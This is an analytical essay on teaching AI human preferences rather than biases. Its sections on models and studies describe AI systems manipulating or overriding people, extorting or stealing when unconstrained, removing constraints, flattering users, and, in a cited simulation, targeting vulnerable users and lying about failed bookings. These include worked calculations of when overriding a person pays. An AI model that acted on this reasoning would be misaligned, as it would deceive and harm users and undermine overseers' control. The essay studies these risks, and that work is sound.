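The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more general objection in 2016. In their view, behavioural welfare economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its wishes. Economists try to remove the distortions and recover what the inner agent wants, but psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. Suppose someone in a cafeteria chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They may know all about both desserts, pay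 full attention and make no error of logic, but feel more drawn to whatever they see first. Without the effect of position, they may have no preference for economists to recover.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists do not need to assume an inner agent with a complete set of rational preferences. They can ask what somebody would choose without a particular error, and use the answer as a guide to what would be good for that person. The student's case supports Hausman, because a tutor can correct the belief that a paper takes two weeks without a theory of everything the student wants. The cafeteria case supports Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, because there is no false belief to correct. The proposal to teach an AI preferences and not biases therefore seems to work best for errors about facts. Where a person's wishes depend on their surroundings and no facts are in dispute,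 there may be no definite preference to teach.

### What a better-informed self would want

Philosophers have tried to define people's mistakes about their own good by asking what they would want if they knew more. Richard Brandt suggested in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant facts. Someone who wants to be a surgeon only because of a television series might lose the desire after a few nights in a hospital.

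Peter Railton gave the idea another form in the 1980s. He held that your good is what a version of you with full information and perfect reasoning would want you, as you actually are, to want. This better self's wants for itself would be a poor guide. It has no use for a map, for example, but it would want you to carry one. The student's better self knows that the paper will take four weeks and would want the student, who does not know this, to start now. This is the right answer, and it does not depend on whether the student has ever chosen well.

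Two objections from the 1990s concern how much the better self has to know. David Sobel argued that comparing two lives requires knowing what each is like to live, and that knowing one may make it impossible to know the other. For instance, part of what it is like to live in a sheltered religious community may be never having seriously considered living elsewhere. Somebody who remembers a dozen other lives cannot experience that. Wiping their memory before each life would help, but they would then have to recall all the lives at once to compare them, and they might recall them badly.

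Connie Rosati asked why anyone should take the better self's advice. A person who had absorbed that much information might have changed beyond recognition in temperament and concerns. If the student would become a monk after learning everything there is to know, it isn't obvious that the student has any reason to become one now, or is mistaken in not wanting to.

Both objections are much weaker when a person lacks only a few facts. Telling the student how long the last nine papers took would not turn them into somebody else. A capable AI might go much further and work out what each of its users would want after centuries of reflection. It would then be acting on the wishes of people who do not exist, and the actual users could not check its results.

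### Favouring the near future

In some disputed cases no fact is missing. Suppose that on Sunday the student thinks about Wednesday evening. There is a party, which would be worth 6 units of enjoyment. Working instead would improve the paper, and the student would get 10 units from the better mark a month later. Like many people, the student gives half weight to anything that is not happening now:

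| | Party | Work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 3 | 5 | Work |
| Wednesday | 6 | 5 | Party |

The usual view is that the student is biased. Going to the party wastes 4 units, and the student saw this on Sunday, when there was no temptation. An AI that took this view would help the student keep to the plan, perhaps by hiding the invitation until Thursday.

But we can also treat the extra weight on the present as something the student values. On Wednesday the student knows exactly what the party and the better mark are like, and cares more about that evening. On Sunday the party was further away and seemed less important than it is. On this view the student would gain 1 unit by going, and the AI took away that gain by hiding the invitation. Bernheim and Rangel describe both positions and say that choices alone cannot decide between them.

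Asking the student which choice should count does not help much. If the AI asks on Sunday, the party is still days away, as it was when the student planned to work. If it asks on Wednesday, the party is close again. On Thursday, with a headache and no progress on the paper, the student may regret going, but may also undervalue the enjoyment now that it is over. If the AI then asks which of these answers should take priority, it must again decide which reply to count, and Bernheim and Rangel see no natural place to stop.

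They also consider breaking the tie by counting only choices that settle the whole plan at one moment, and ignoring plans that people carry out in stages. Their mathematics then favours the earliest point of view, partly because some preferences can't be observed. People on Wednesday can't choose what to do on the previous Sunday, so their choices never show how much they care about the past. This means choices made later can't show that an earlier plan was worse overall. Favouring the earliest point of view would favour working, but the result depends on which day the observer counts as the first.

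Full information does not resolve the case either, since the student already has it. The remaining question is how much a person's present should count against their future, and sensible people answer it differently. Some ask their friends to keep them at home on Wednesday, while others would be furious if anyone did. An AI could reasonably use such requests as evidence about that person. It would have less justification for applying one answer to everybody because a textbook lists "present bias" among the biases.

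### Reasons, values and axioms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong starting point, because people construct them from reasons and values. The student might prefer the party to working on the paper because a friend is moving abroad, in which case the preference will not recur next week, or because the paper is boring, in which case it will. An AI that has recorded only the ranking cannot tell whether to expect the same preference again, or whether the student would stand by it.

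The paper models choice in three stages. People evaluate the options by several standards, such as friendship, enjoyment and duty, then weigh these standards against one another as far as they can, and then decide. The second stage may fail when, for example, someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom. They may be unable to rank the two, which doesn't mean they consider them equally good. A single reward function always ranks them, so an AI that used one would have to treat the person's hesitation as an error, even though it may be an accurate response to a hard choice.

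For mistakes, the paper recommends assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would narrow down the errors an AI has to consider and give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. According to the paper, it might also exclude the degenerate explanations that a preference for simplicity lets through. But longer thought doesn't always prevent mistakes. The psychology students who predicted when they would finish their theses were too optimistic even when they imagined everything going wrong.

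Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, propose relying less on what people do and more on principles they agree with. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational axioms but bad at following them, so an AI that learns from behaviour will copy people's confusion. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results fit the first half of this argument well, at least for the students they tested.

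Transitivity is the favourite example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. A dealer can swap A for C, C for B and B for A, leaving the collector with the original stamp and 30 cents less. To avoid such circles, Rodemann and colleagues recommend a procedure that infers missing comparisons from known ones. If someone says they prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, the program infers the other six comparisons without asking.

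This saves people effort, but it makes the early answers more important. If the choice of B over C was a slip, the program infers other preferences from it and skips the questions that might have revealed the mistake. Transitivity also has exceptions. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. If each cup in a row of a thousand has one more grain than the cup before it, a drinker may be indifferent between every cup and the next, and still much prefer the first to the last. A program that applied transitivity to indifference would conclude that the drinker does not care how much sugar is in the coffee.

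Rodemann and colleagues also compared two methods of choosing each next word from a language model's predictions. One method scored better on similarity to human writing, and the other on a measure of coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method, by 66 per cent to 34 for coherence and 59 to 41 for fluency. Stated principles were therefore a better guide than imitation to what readers wanted, but the researchers had to ask readers to find this out.

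Axioms require a person's preferences to be consistent, but even if everyone agreed on the axioms, they would not specify what those preferences are. If the student ranks finishing the paper early first, on time second and late last, that order is transitive, but so is the reverse order. An AI that had only the axioms could help the student be consistent without knowing whether the student wanted to finish on time.

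## How a capable optimiser could bypass preferences as well

Suppose an AI knew for certain that the student wants to finish papers on time and that every two-week plan is a mistake. It would have fully separated this student's preferences from their biases, but it could still ignore that knowledge or use it for its own ends.

Gorman and Armstrong accept part of this objection, because preferences reveal much of a person's policy. They warn that a constrained AI could use knowledge of the policy to remove its constraints.

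An AI can also use preferences as leverage. Suppose the writing service holds back a finished draft and demands an extra fee. If an on-time paper is worth 1 to the student and a late one 0.2, the student can rationally pay up to 0.8. An AI could calculate how much to demand from the student's preferences alone, without knowing anything about biases.

### Knowing what people want without pursuing it

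An AI can predict what people want and aim for something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has compared this to contraception. People understand that sex evolved for reproduction, but that doesn't make them object to contraceptives.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* started a long debate about this in 2023. Barnett argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI had expected two separate difficulties. The first was specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and the second was making an AI care about maximising it. Barnett thought OpenAI's GPT-4, then new, showed that the first was easier than they had expected.

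Some of the evidence about their expectations came from stories. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, which is only part of what they want. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magical broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

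Barnett's point was that GPT-4's judgements about human values were available to its users, whereas an AI that merely understood those values might lie about them or stay silent. Developers could ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as the function they needed. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand them.

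Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that the hard part is shaping what an AI prefers, and that predicting what people will approve of had never looked like the main difficulty. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than getting in a single bit of information. In his view, better predictions help with this no more than smoother ball-bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. He admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4, but denied that it changed this part of the argument.

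A commenter suggested that GPT-4 might have made it much easier to specify human values, because developers could write a short piece of code telling the AI to ask GPT-4 what is good instead of describing those values themselves. Another replied that a short piece of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. A third thought this comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks the context, while a language model built into the AI would share its understanding of the situation.

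However, better understanding may not favour the right goal. One participant pointed out that as an AI's model of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to specify in terms of that model, including the wrong ones. Developers need the right goal to become easier to specify relative to the others. An AI with some unrelated long-term goal could also do well in training, because it would see that behaving as its developers want now would help it pursue that goal later.

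Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not have them. Developers can change how a language model behaves, for example by making it flatter users less, and one commenter didn't see how anyone could confidently deny that this is evidence of control over its motives. Another granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the important question was whether a powerful AI would care about them robustly. On this view, it would need to have no competing concerns, keep serving people rather than start seeking their approval, and still care about their preferences under much stronger optimisation, such as a long run as an independent agent.

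Barnett's argument therefore makes separating preferences from biases look more achievable. Developers could probably use a model like GPT-4 to find out that the student does not want to be late. But this does not show what an AI built to earn fees would do with the same judgement. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, two recommenders had equally accurate information about the user's tastes, but only the one designed to satisfy those tastes left the user better off.

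### When it pays to change the person

An AI that earns reward by satisfying people's preferences has a reason to learn them, but it may also have a reason to replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann model this in an appendix to their paper on Occam's razor. The methods they consider range from manipulative advertising and propaganda to drug injections and coercive brain surgery.

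They add a switch to their model of a person. While the switch is off, the person follows their usual policy, which is initially assumed to be perfectly rational. If the AI turns the switch on, the person follows whatever policy best serves a new reward function. The AI decides once, at the start, whether to turn the switch on and, if so, which reward function to use.

Suppose the AI gives the student an overwhelming desire to press a button on the service's website every morning. Call the student's original reward function R and the new one A. Three explanations fit what the student does with the switch off and on:

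| What the student wants | Rationality | What happened when the AI turned on the switch |
|---|---|---|
| R with the switch off, A with it on | Rational throughout | The student acquired a new desire and pursues it competently |
| R with the switch off, A with it on | Rational only with the switch off | The AI took control of the student, but by coincidence makes them do what they now want |
| R throughout | Rational only with the switch off | The student wants what they always wanted, and the AI forces them to do something else |

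A student who wanted R and was rational throughout would behave the same way in both positions, so the evidence rules out that explanation. The other three all fit the evidence. Most people would choose the last of these, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect the reward function in the first two, which they call "twisted", to be very improbable under any reasonable starting assumptions.

The AI may act on it anyway. Let ε be the probability that the twisted reward function is correct. Then

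Value of leaving the student alone = best value under R

Value of the override = ε × (best value under A) + (1 − ε) × (value under R of the student's new behaviour)

Suppose ε is 0.05. The untouched student achieves 0.60 under R, because good papers are hard to write. Pressing a button is easy, so the altered student achieves the maximum of 1 under A. It takes only a moment each morning, so the student still achieves 0.59 under R. The override is then worth

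0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.6105

which is more than 0.60. An AI that is 95 per cent sure the student never wanted to press buttons will still make them do it.

With these figures, the override is worth more than leaving the student alone whenever ε is above about 0.024. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance that God exists outweighs everything else because the promised reward is so large. The AI also chooses A, so it can look for a desire that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the rest of the person's life. If pressing the button took enough of the day to reduce the student's achievement under R to 0.50, the override would be worth only 0.525, and the AI would leave the student alone.

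This search also shows a weakness in their test for overriding, which relies on high regret under the person's own reward function. Here the regret is only 0.60 − 0.59, or 0.01. The test can therefore be least likely to catch the overrides that the AI ranks highest.

Overriding looks easy in the model because the switch always works and carries no penalty. In the example, the AI gains only 0.0105, so a penalty just above that would make it leave the student alone. A more certain AI would also leave the student alone. If it had separated preferences from biases perfectly, ε would be zero, and it could gain nothing by altering a rational person.

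#### Taking over from someone who makes mistakes

The real student is not rational. Suppose bad planning reduces what they achieve from 0.60 to 0.45. The AI can turn on the switch and choose R as the new reward function. The student still wants the same things but now pursues them perfectly, and achieves 0.60. The AI gains 0.15 by taking control, even if it is certain that R is correct.

Perfectly separating preferences from biases does least to answer this version of the objection. Once an AI knows exactly what someone wants, it can measure how far they fall short, and a larger shortfall gives it a stronger reason to take over. Keeping it ignorant of biases would not help much, because it could still see the shortfall in the late papers, whatever the cause. Milli and colleagues had earlier argued that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong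 and Mindermann describe their result as the darker side of that argument.

Their definition of an override has an odd result here. If the AI takes control and makes the student plan perfectly, regret is zero, so this does not count as an override. If it leaves the student alone, regret is 0.15, so failing to make them rational does count as one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge the problem and say their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

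### When an AI has no need to bargain

Gorman and Armstrong claim that an AI must offer a decent trade. This assumes that people have something the AI cannot get without their agreement, which may stop being true as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the writing service can earn 100 by helping the student, at a cost of 30, for a profit of 70. It could instead spend 5 on breaking into the university's account and taking the 100, though it would get nothing if caught.

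| Chance of success | Expected gain from the theft | Penalty that would make honest work pay better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55 | None needed |
| 90% | 85 | More than 150 |
| 99% | 94 | More than 2,400 |

The service's knowledge of the student is the same in every row. At 60 per cent it offers a fair exchange, but at 90 per cent it steals unless the penalty for getting caught is high enough. The required penalty rises steeply as failure becomes less likely, and people must be able to impose it.

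The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have raised the same doubt about deterrence. In a reply to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories*, they say it is not clear that humanity could plausibly deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. They are considering failures over thousands of years, a period over which they think even nation-states pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophes.

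In their 2022 proposal, Gorman and Armstrong made the claim about trade for constrained AIs, such as a video recommender that cannot force anybody to watch. The claim can therefore survive the objection that a far more powerful AI would not need to bargain. But it depends on the constraints holding, and Gorman and Armstrong expect an AI to become better at removing them as it learns more about people.

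Armstrong recommends that AIs "at all power and alignment levels" learn preferences rather than biases, which includes AIs that this defence doesn't cover. The recommendation could still be right as a comparison, since an AI that can take whatever it wants may be no more dangerous if it knows what people like than if it knows how to trick them. But its knowledge of people's preferences would not protect them. For an AI that might become very powerful, Gorman and Armstrong argue instead that it may have to know most or all human preferences before its developers release it without restrictions, but this helps only if the AI also adopts those preferences.

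### A preference against manipulation

People do not want others to lie to them, manipulate them or take over their lives. An AI that learned and adopted all their preferences would adopt these too, so it would have a reason not to override anyone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed a version of this reply in *Corrigibility* (2017). An AI is corrigible, in Christiano's broad sense, if it helps people to find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

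Christiano would build an AI that serves people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about the AI. When someone pressed the off button, it would switch off because that person wanted it to. It would not need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want this or that they object to lies. If it were considering a plan because the plan would deceive its user, the AI could usually predict easily how happy the user would be with it. Christiano expects smarter AIs to be better at such predictions.

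This reply exposes an important assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix. They extend the person's reward function to the overridden state by ignoring the switch, so the person in their model has no objection to the override itself. Suppose the student does object, and the objection is worth 0.10. The new behaviour is then worth only 0.49 under R, and the override only

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.5155

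The AI now leaves the rational student alone. Any objection worth more than about 0.021 would rule out every choice of A if the AI gave the twisted reward function a probability of at most 0.05.

The student who plans badly would need a stronger objection to stop the AI, because taking over would gain them 0.15 and lose them only 0.10. If the student really loses 0.10, they would accept the help on balance, and the AI could simply ask. But if the true loss is 0.30 and the AI has wrongly learned 0.10, it takes over expecting the student to end up with 0.50 and leaves them with 0.30, less than the 0.45 they had before.

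The reply therefore holds for an AI that changes people in order to satisfy them, provided it has learned how much they mind being changed, but not for one that knows their preferences and pursues something else. Such an AI could hide its manipulation because it knows people resent it. An AI strong enough to act without people's agreement is safe on this account only if it has adopted their preferences.

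Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that people want not to be fooled, but ask how much anyone should rely on an AI having learned this preference correctly. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* looks for definitions of "manipulation" and "respect for preferences" that would still work if an AI looked for loopholes or came to understand the world in new terms. It raises the concern that an AI's looser wish to behave well towards people would give way to a strong desire for some particular outcome, especially since the AI can influence what people want.

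Armstrong doubted that developers could avoid the difficulty by aiming for corrigibility first. *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) argues that outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. For instance, if an AI advises the student on a career, almost anything it says will influence what they later want. It would have to know a good deal about the student's values to decide which influences are acceptable.

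### How small errors grow

Even an AI that has adopted people's preferences will have learned them imperfectly. These errors are more dangerous in a capable optimiser because it chooses the plan that scores highest, and a plan may score highest because the AI has overrated it.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam. Marks measure students' knowledge fairly well when they study the subject, but when they practise on past papers, marks increasingly measure how good they are at passing exams. The highest marks are then the least reliable guide to what students know. An AI that has learned what people approve of, as in their transit example, is like a student with the past papers.

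When people reject bad designs and repair the AI, they also select somewhat for faults they don't notice, because those faults survive. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker than the selection inside an AI that compares designs using its own model of human approval, because the AI compares designs far more often.

Feedback can have the same effect during training. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* warns that training that reinforces every misrepresentation people fail to catch could lead to a world where all the metrics look great but the reality behind them is awful or hollow. The essay considers having people rate a fixed set of descriptions instead, perhaps from fiction or news reports. As long as the ratings did not affect which descriptions came next, there would be little systematic pressure towards deception.

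A simple calculation shows why searching harder makes rare errors matter more. Suppose the AI judges most plans accurately, but one in 10,000 exploits a gap in what it has learned and scores higher than any good plan. If the plans are independent of one another, the chance that the AI comes across at least one of these, and therefore picks a bad plan, is

| Plans considered | Chance of picking a bad plan |
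|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

Developers who tested the AI on small searches might see no problem. Its reward function would have the same errors after release, but the AI would then search widely enough to find them.

Not all errors behave like this. Suppose the true values of plans and the AI's errors both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Out of a thousand plans, the one that looks best is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, while the one that is truly best is 3.2 better. With a million plans, the figures are 3.4 and 4.9. As the number of plans grows, the AI overrates its choice by more, but the choice still improves. Strong optimisation does the most damage when a few errors are enormous. A commenter on *Corrigibility* expected errors about what people value to include more extreme cases than a bell curve allows,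 and suggested that an AI should assume something close to the worst about any plan whose value it was unsure of.

Christiano hopes that small errors will correct themselves. An AI that roughly knows what people want also knows that they would prefer it to know better, so it should help them improve it and build successors that are closer to what they want. Developers would then not have to get the AI exactly right at the start. But Christiano accepts that this would not work if the AI helped only because doing so served its own version of people's long-term values. Even a slight difference between its version and theirs would then make it their adversary, because it could serve its version better by preventing the correction.

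Yudkowsky worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then apply the same principle in extreme ways once it was more intelligent. Christiano disagrees, arguing that under this plan corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons instead of being a rule for it to reinterpret. But he grants that an AI that has learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar situations and would need some other protection against that.

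The size of the errors also affects how reassuring GPT-4's moral judgement should be. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to require better moral judgement than an ordinary person's. That standard may be good enough for rating plans that people might think of. But a capable optimiser would search through far more plans than any person could and choose the one the judge rated highest, even if that rating was a mistake.

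## What systems trained on clicks and approval have done

A recommender that learns from clicks can exploit human errors without a theory of them. If people click on a certain kind of headline and regret it, training makes such headlines more common, and nobody has to tell the system why they work. A chatbot that learns from users' approval can learn to flatter them in the same way. Keeping lists of biases out of the training data would not prevent either problem.

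It is harder to show that this has happened, because a system can get more clicks whether people are making mistakes, have come to want something new, or are getting more of what they wanted all along.

### Clicks on a film site

Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, compared six recommenders on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and look for new ones. Each of the 1,508 participants had one of the six, and the researchers followed them for a month. One recommender had learned to predict how many stars a user would give a film. Another had learned to predict positive actions, which meant giving a film at least four stars, clicking for details or adding it to a wishlist. Lower ratings and clicks on "not interested" counted as negative actions.

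| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further recommendation pages per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Further pages with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

The recommender trained on actions got more of both kinds. The number of visits did not differ significantly, so users viewed more pages per visit. Across the experiment, people who browsed more of the further pages tended to be less satisfied, so Zhao and colleagues count extra browsing as a drawback. But the difference in satisfaction between these two recommenders was not significant. With only about 60 answers per recommender to each survey question, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

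Someone who looks through 73 pages may be enjoying the films or struggling to find one to watch. The researchers did not ask which, so the study does not show that the recommender exploited a bias or changed anyone's preferences. It does suggest that the extra browsing was avoidable, because a recommender that combined predicted ratings with predicted actions got nearly as many positive actions on the front page without significantly increasing views of further pages.

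### When longer visits leave people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a website trained on clicks to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as a post or a video, there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next item, whatever the reflective side wants. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. An item is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. Then

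Expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they consumed after having had enough. If the expected value is negative, the user's reflective side chooses not to visit the site at all.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
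|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows can't be distinguished using only the length of visits. In both, a change to the content lengthened visits from five items to eight, but one change made the user better off and the other worse off. If a site kept increasing moreishness, visits would get longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest visits along this path leave the user with no benefit.

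Moreish content is not always harmful, since what appeals to a user's impulsive side may also please their reflective side. Suppose p measures how moreish the content is, and each item's value rises by 0.8p. Visits get longer and the user benefits more until p reaches 0.5, when the user consumes six items and gains 6. Beyond that point the benefit falls, while visits lengthen to nearly 14 items.

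In Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender, users lost out because the system aimed only to get videos watched. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the site is meant to make its users happy, but it harms them because it treats long visits as a sign of happiness. The model cannot show that real users are making mistakes, because it rests on the normative assumption that a person's actual preferences are those of their reflective side.

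### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

Asking people what they want can provide more information. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm selected tweets by predicting what each user would engage with. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets it had selected for each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed users both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

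The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a scale on which researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | Twitter's selection compared with the most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
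| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, the algorithm appears to have favoured people's impulses over what they say they want. This is better evidence of an exploited bias than the film study provides, but it is still indirect. The extra time may have gone to non-political tweets, since users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall. People may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they enjoy angry politics.

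Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents. If favouring one's own side is a bias, it affected people's considered answers as well as their clicks. But it may instead be something they value.

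The readers' lower opinion of the other side could be the start of a change in preference, but the researchers measured it straight after each tweet. They cite a study that followed Facebook and Instagram users for two weeks to three months and found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

### A chatbot that users liked too much

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

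The update combined several changes, one of which rewarded the model in training for responses that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The chatbot had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

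An exploited bias would explain this well. People enjoy being agreed with, click thumbs-up and may be worse off later. But OpenAI published no evidence on how individual users fared, and it says only that the thumbs ratings likely played a role. Some of those users may have wanted encouragement and been glad to get it.

### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of training in a simulation. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations concerned personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful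 behaviour wherever this earned approval.

In one test, only 2 per cent of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. Short descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to give the first group harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else suitable advice, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. It learned to identify the vulnerable users from the ratings and clues in their descriptions, without being taught which weaknesses people have.

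Such behaviour is easy to miss. A tester who posed as 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of never encountering it. This model also scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before the training. The researchers tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model learned to talk users out of booking, instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded as it had without the filter.

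The false claims about bookings did not exploit a bias, because the users could not see that the booking had failed and made no error in believing the chatbot. Their preferences did not change either, since they still wanted the ticket. The conversations about personal problems come closer to exploiting a bias, but only because Williams and colleagues decided that approving of harmful encouragement is a weakness. Hardly anyone would disagree, but their users were all simulated and had no lives outside the conversation that could prove them right. For evidence from real people, they point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead people about the answers to factual and coding questions.

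### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often, on average, than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

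They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. The table shows how the endorsing replies changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

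| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Participants still rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return for similar advice.

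Most of this looks like a change in belief. People who think they did nothing wrong have less reason to apologise, even if they value the friendship as much as before. In the imagined disputes, the belief was probably mistaken, at least by the standards of the Reddit forum. In the real conflicts, only the participant's side was available, so nobody can say whether endorsement made people's judgement worse or criticism made them too hard on themselves. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

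The higher quality ratings could reflect a real preference for comfort, but participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were influenced more. They seem to have wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one. This is the clearest sign of an exploited bias among the human studies here, because people were mistaken about what they were getting, whoever was right in the dispute.

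Other research also suggests that sycophancy works through false beliefs. *SWAY* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, summarises findings that agreeable models make people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who had talked to an agreeable model also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

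### Agreement that is useful

A chatbot should sometimes change its answer when a user objects. It should disagree with a student who says two weeks is plenty for a paper, but believe a student who says the deadline has moved. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a study of medical and mathematical questions that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases. Models gave up a correct answer in only 14.7 per cent of cases, about a quarter of those the study counted as sycophantic.

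The two kinds of agreement may also be hard to separate inside a model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the effects of removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in a model. The model became much less sycophantic and kept most of its other abilities, but it also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. Removing flattery may therefore make a model worse at learning what its user wants.

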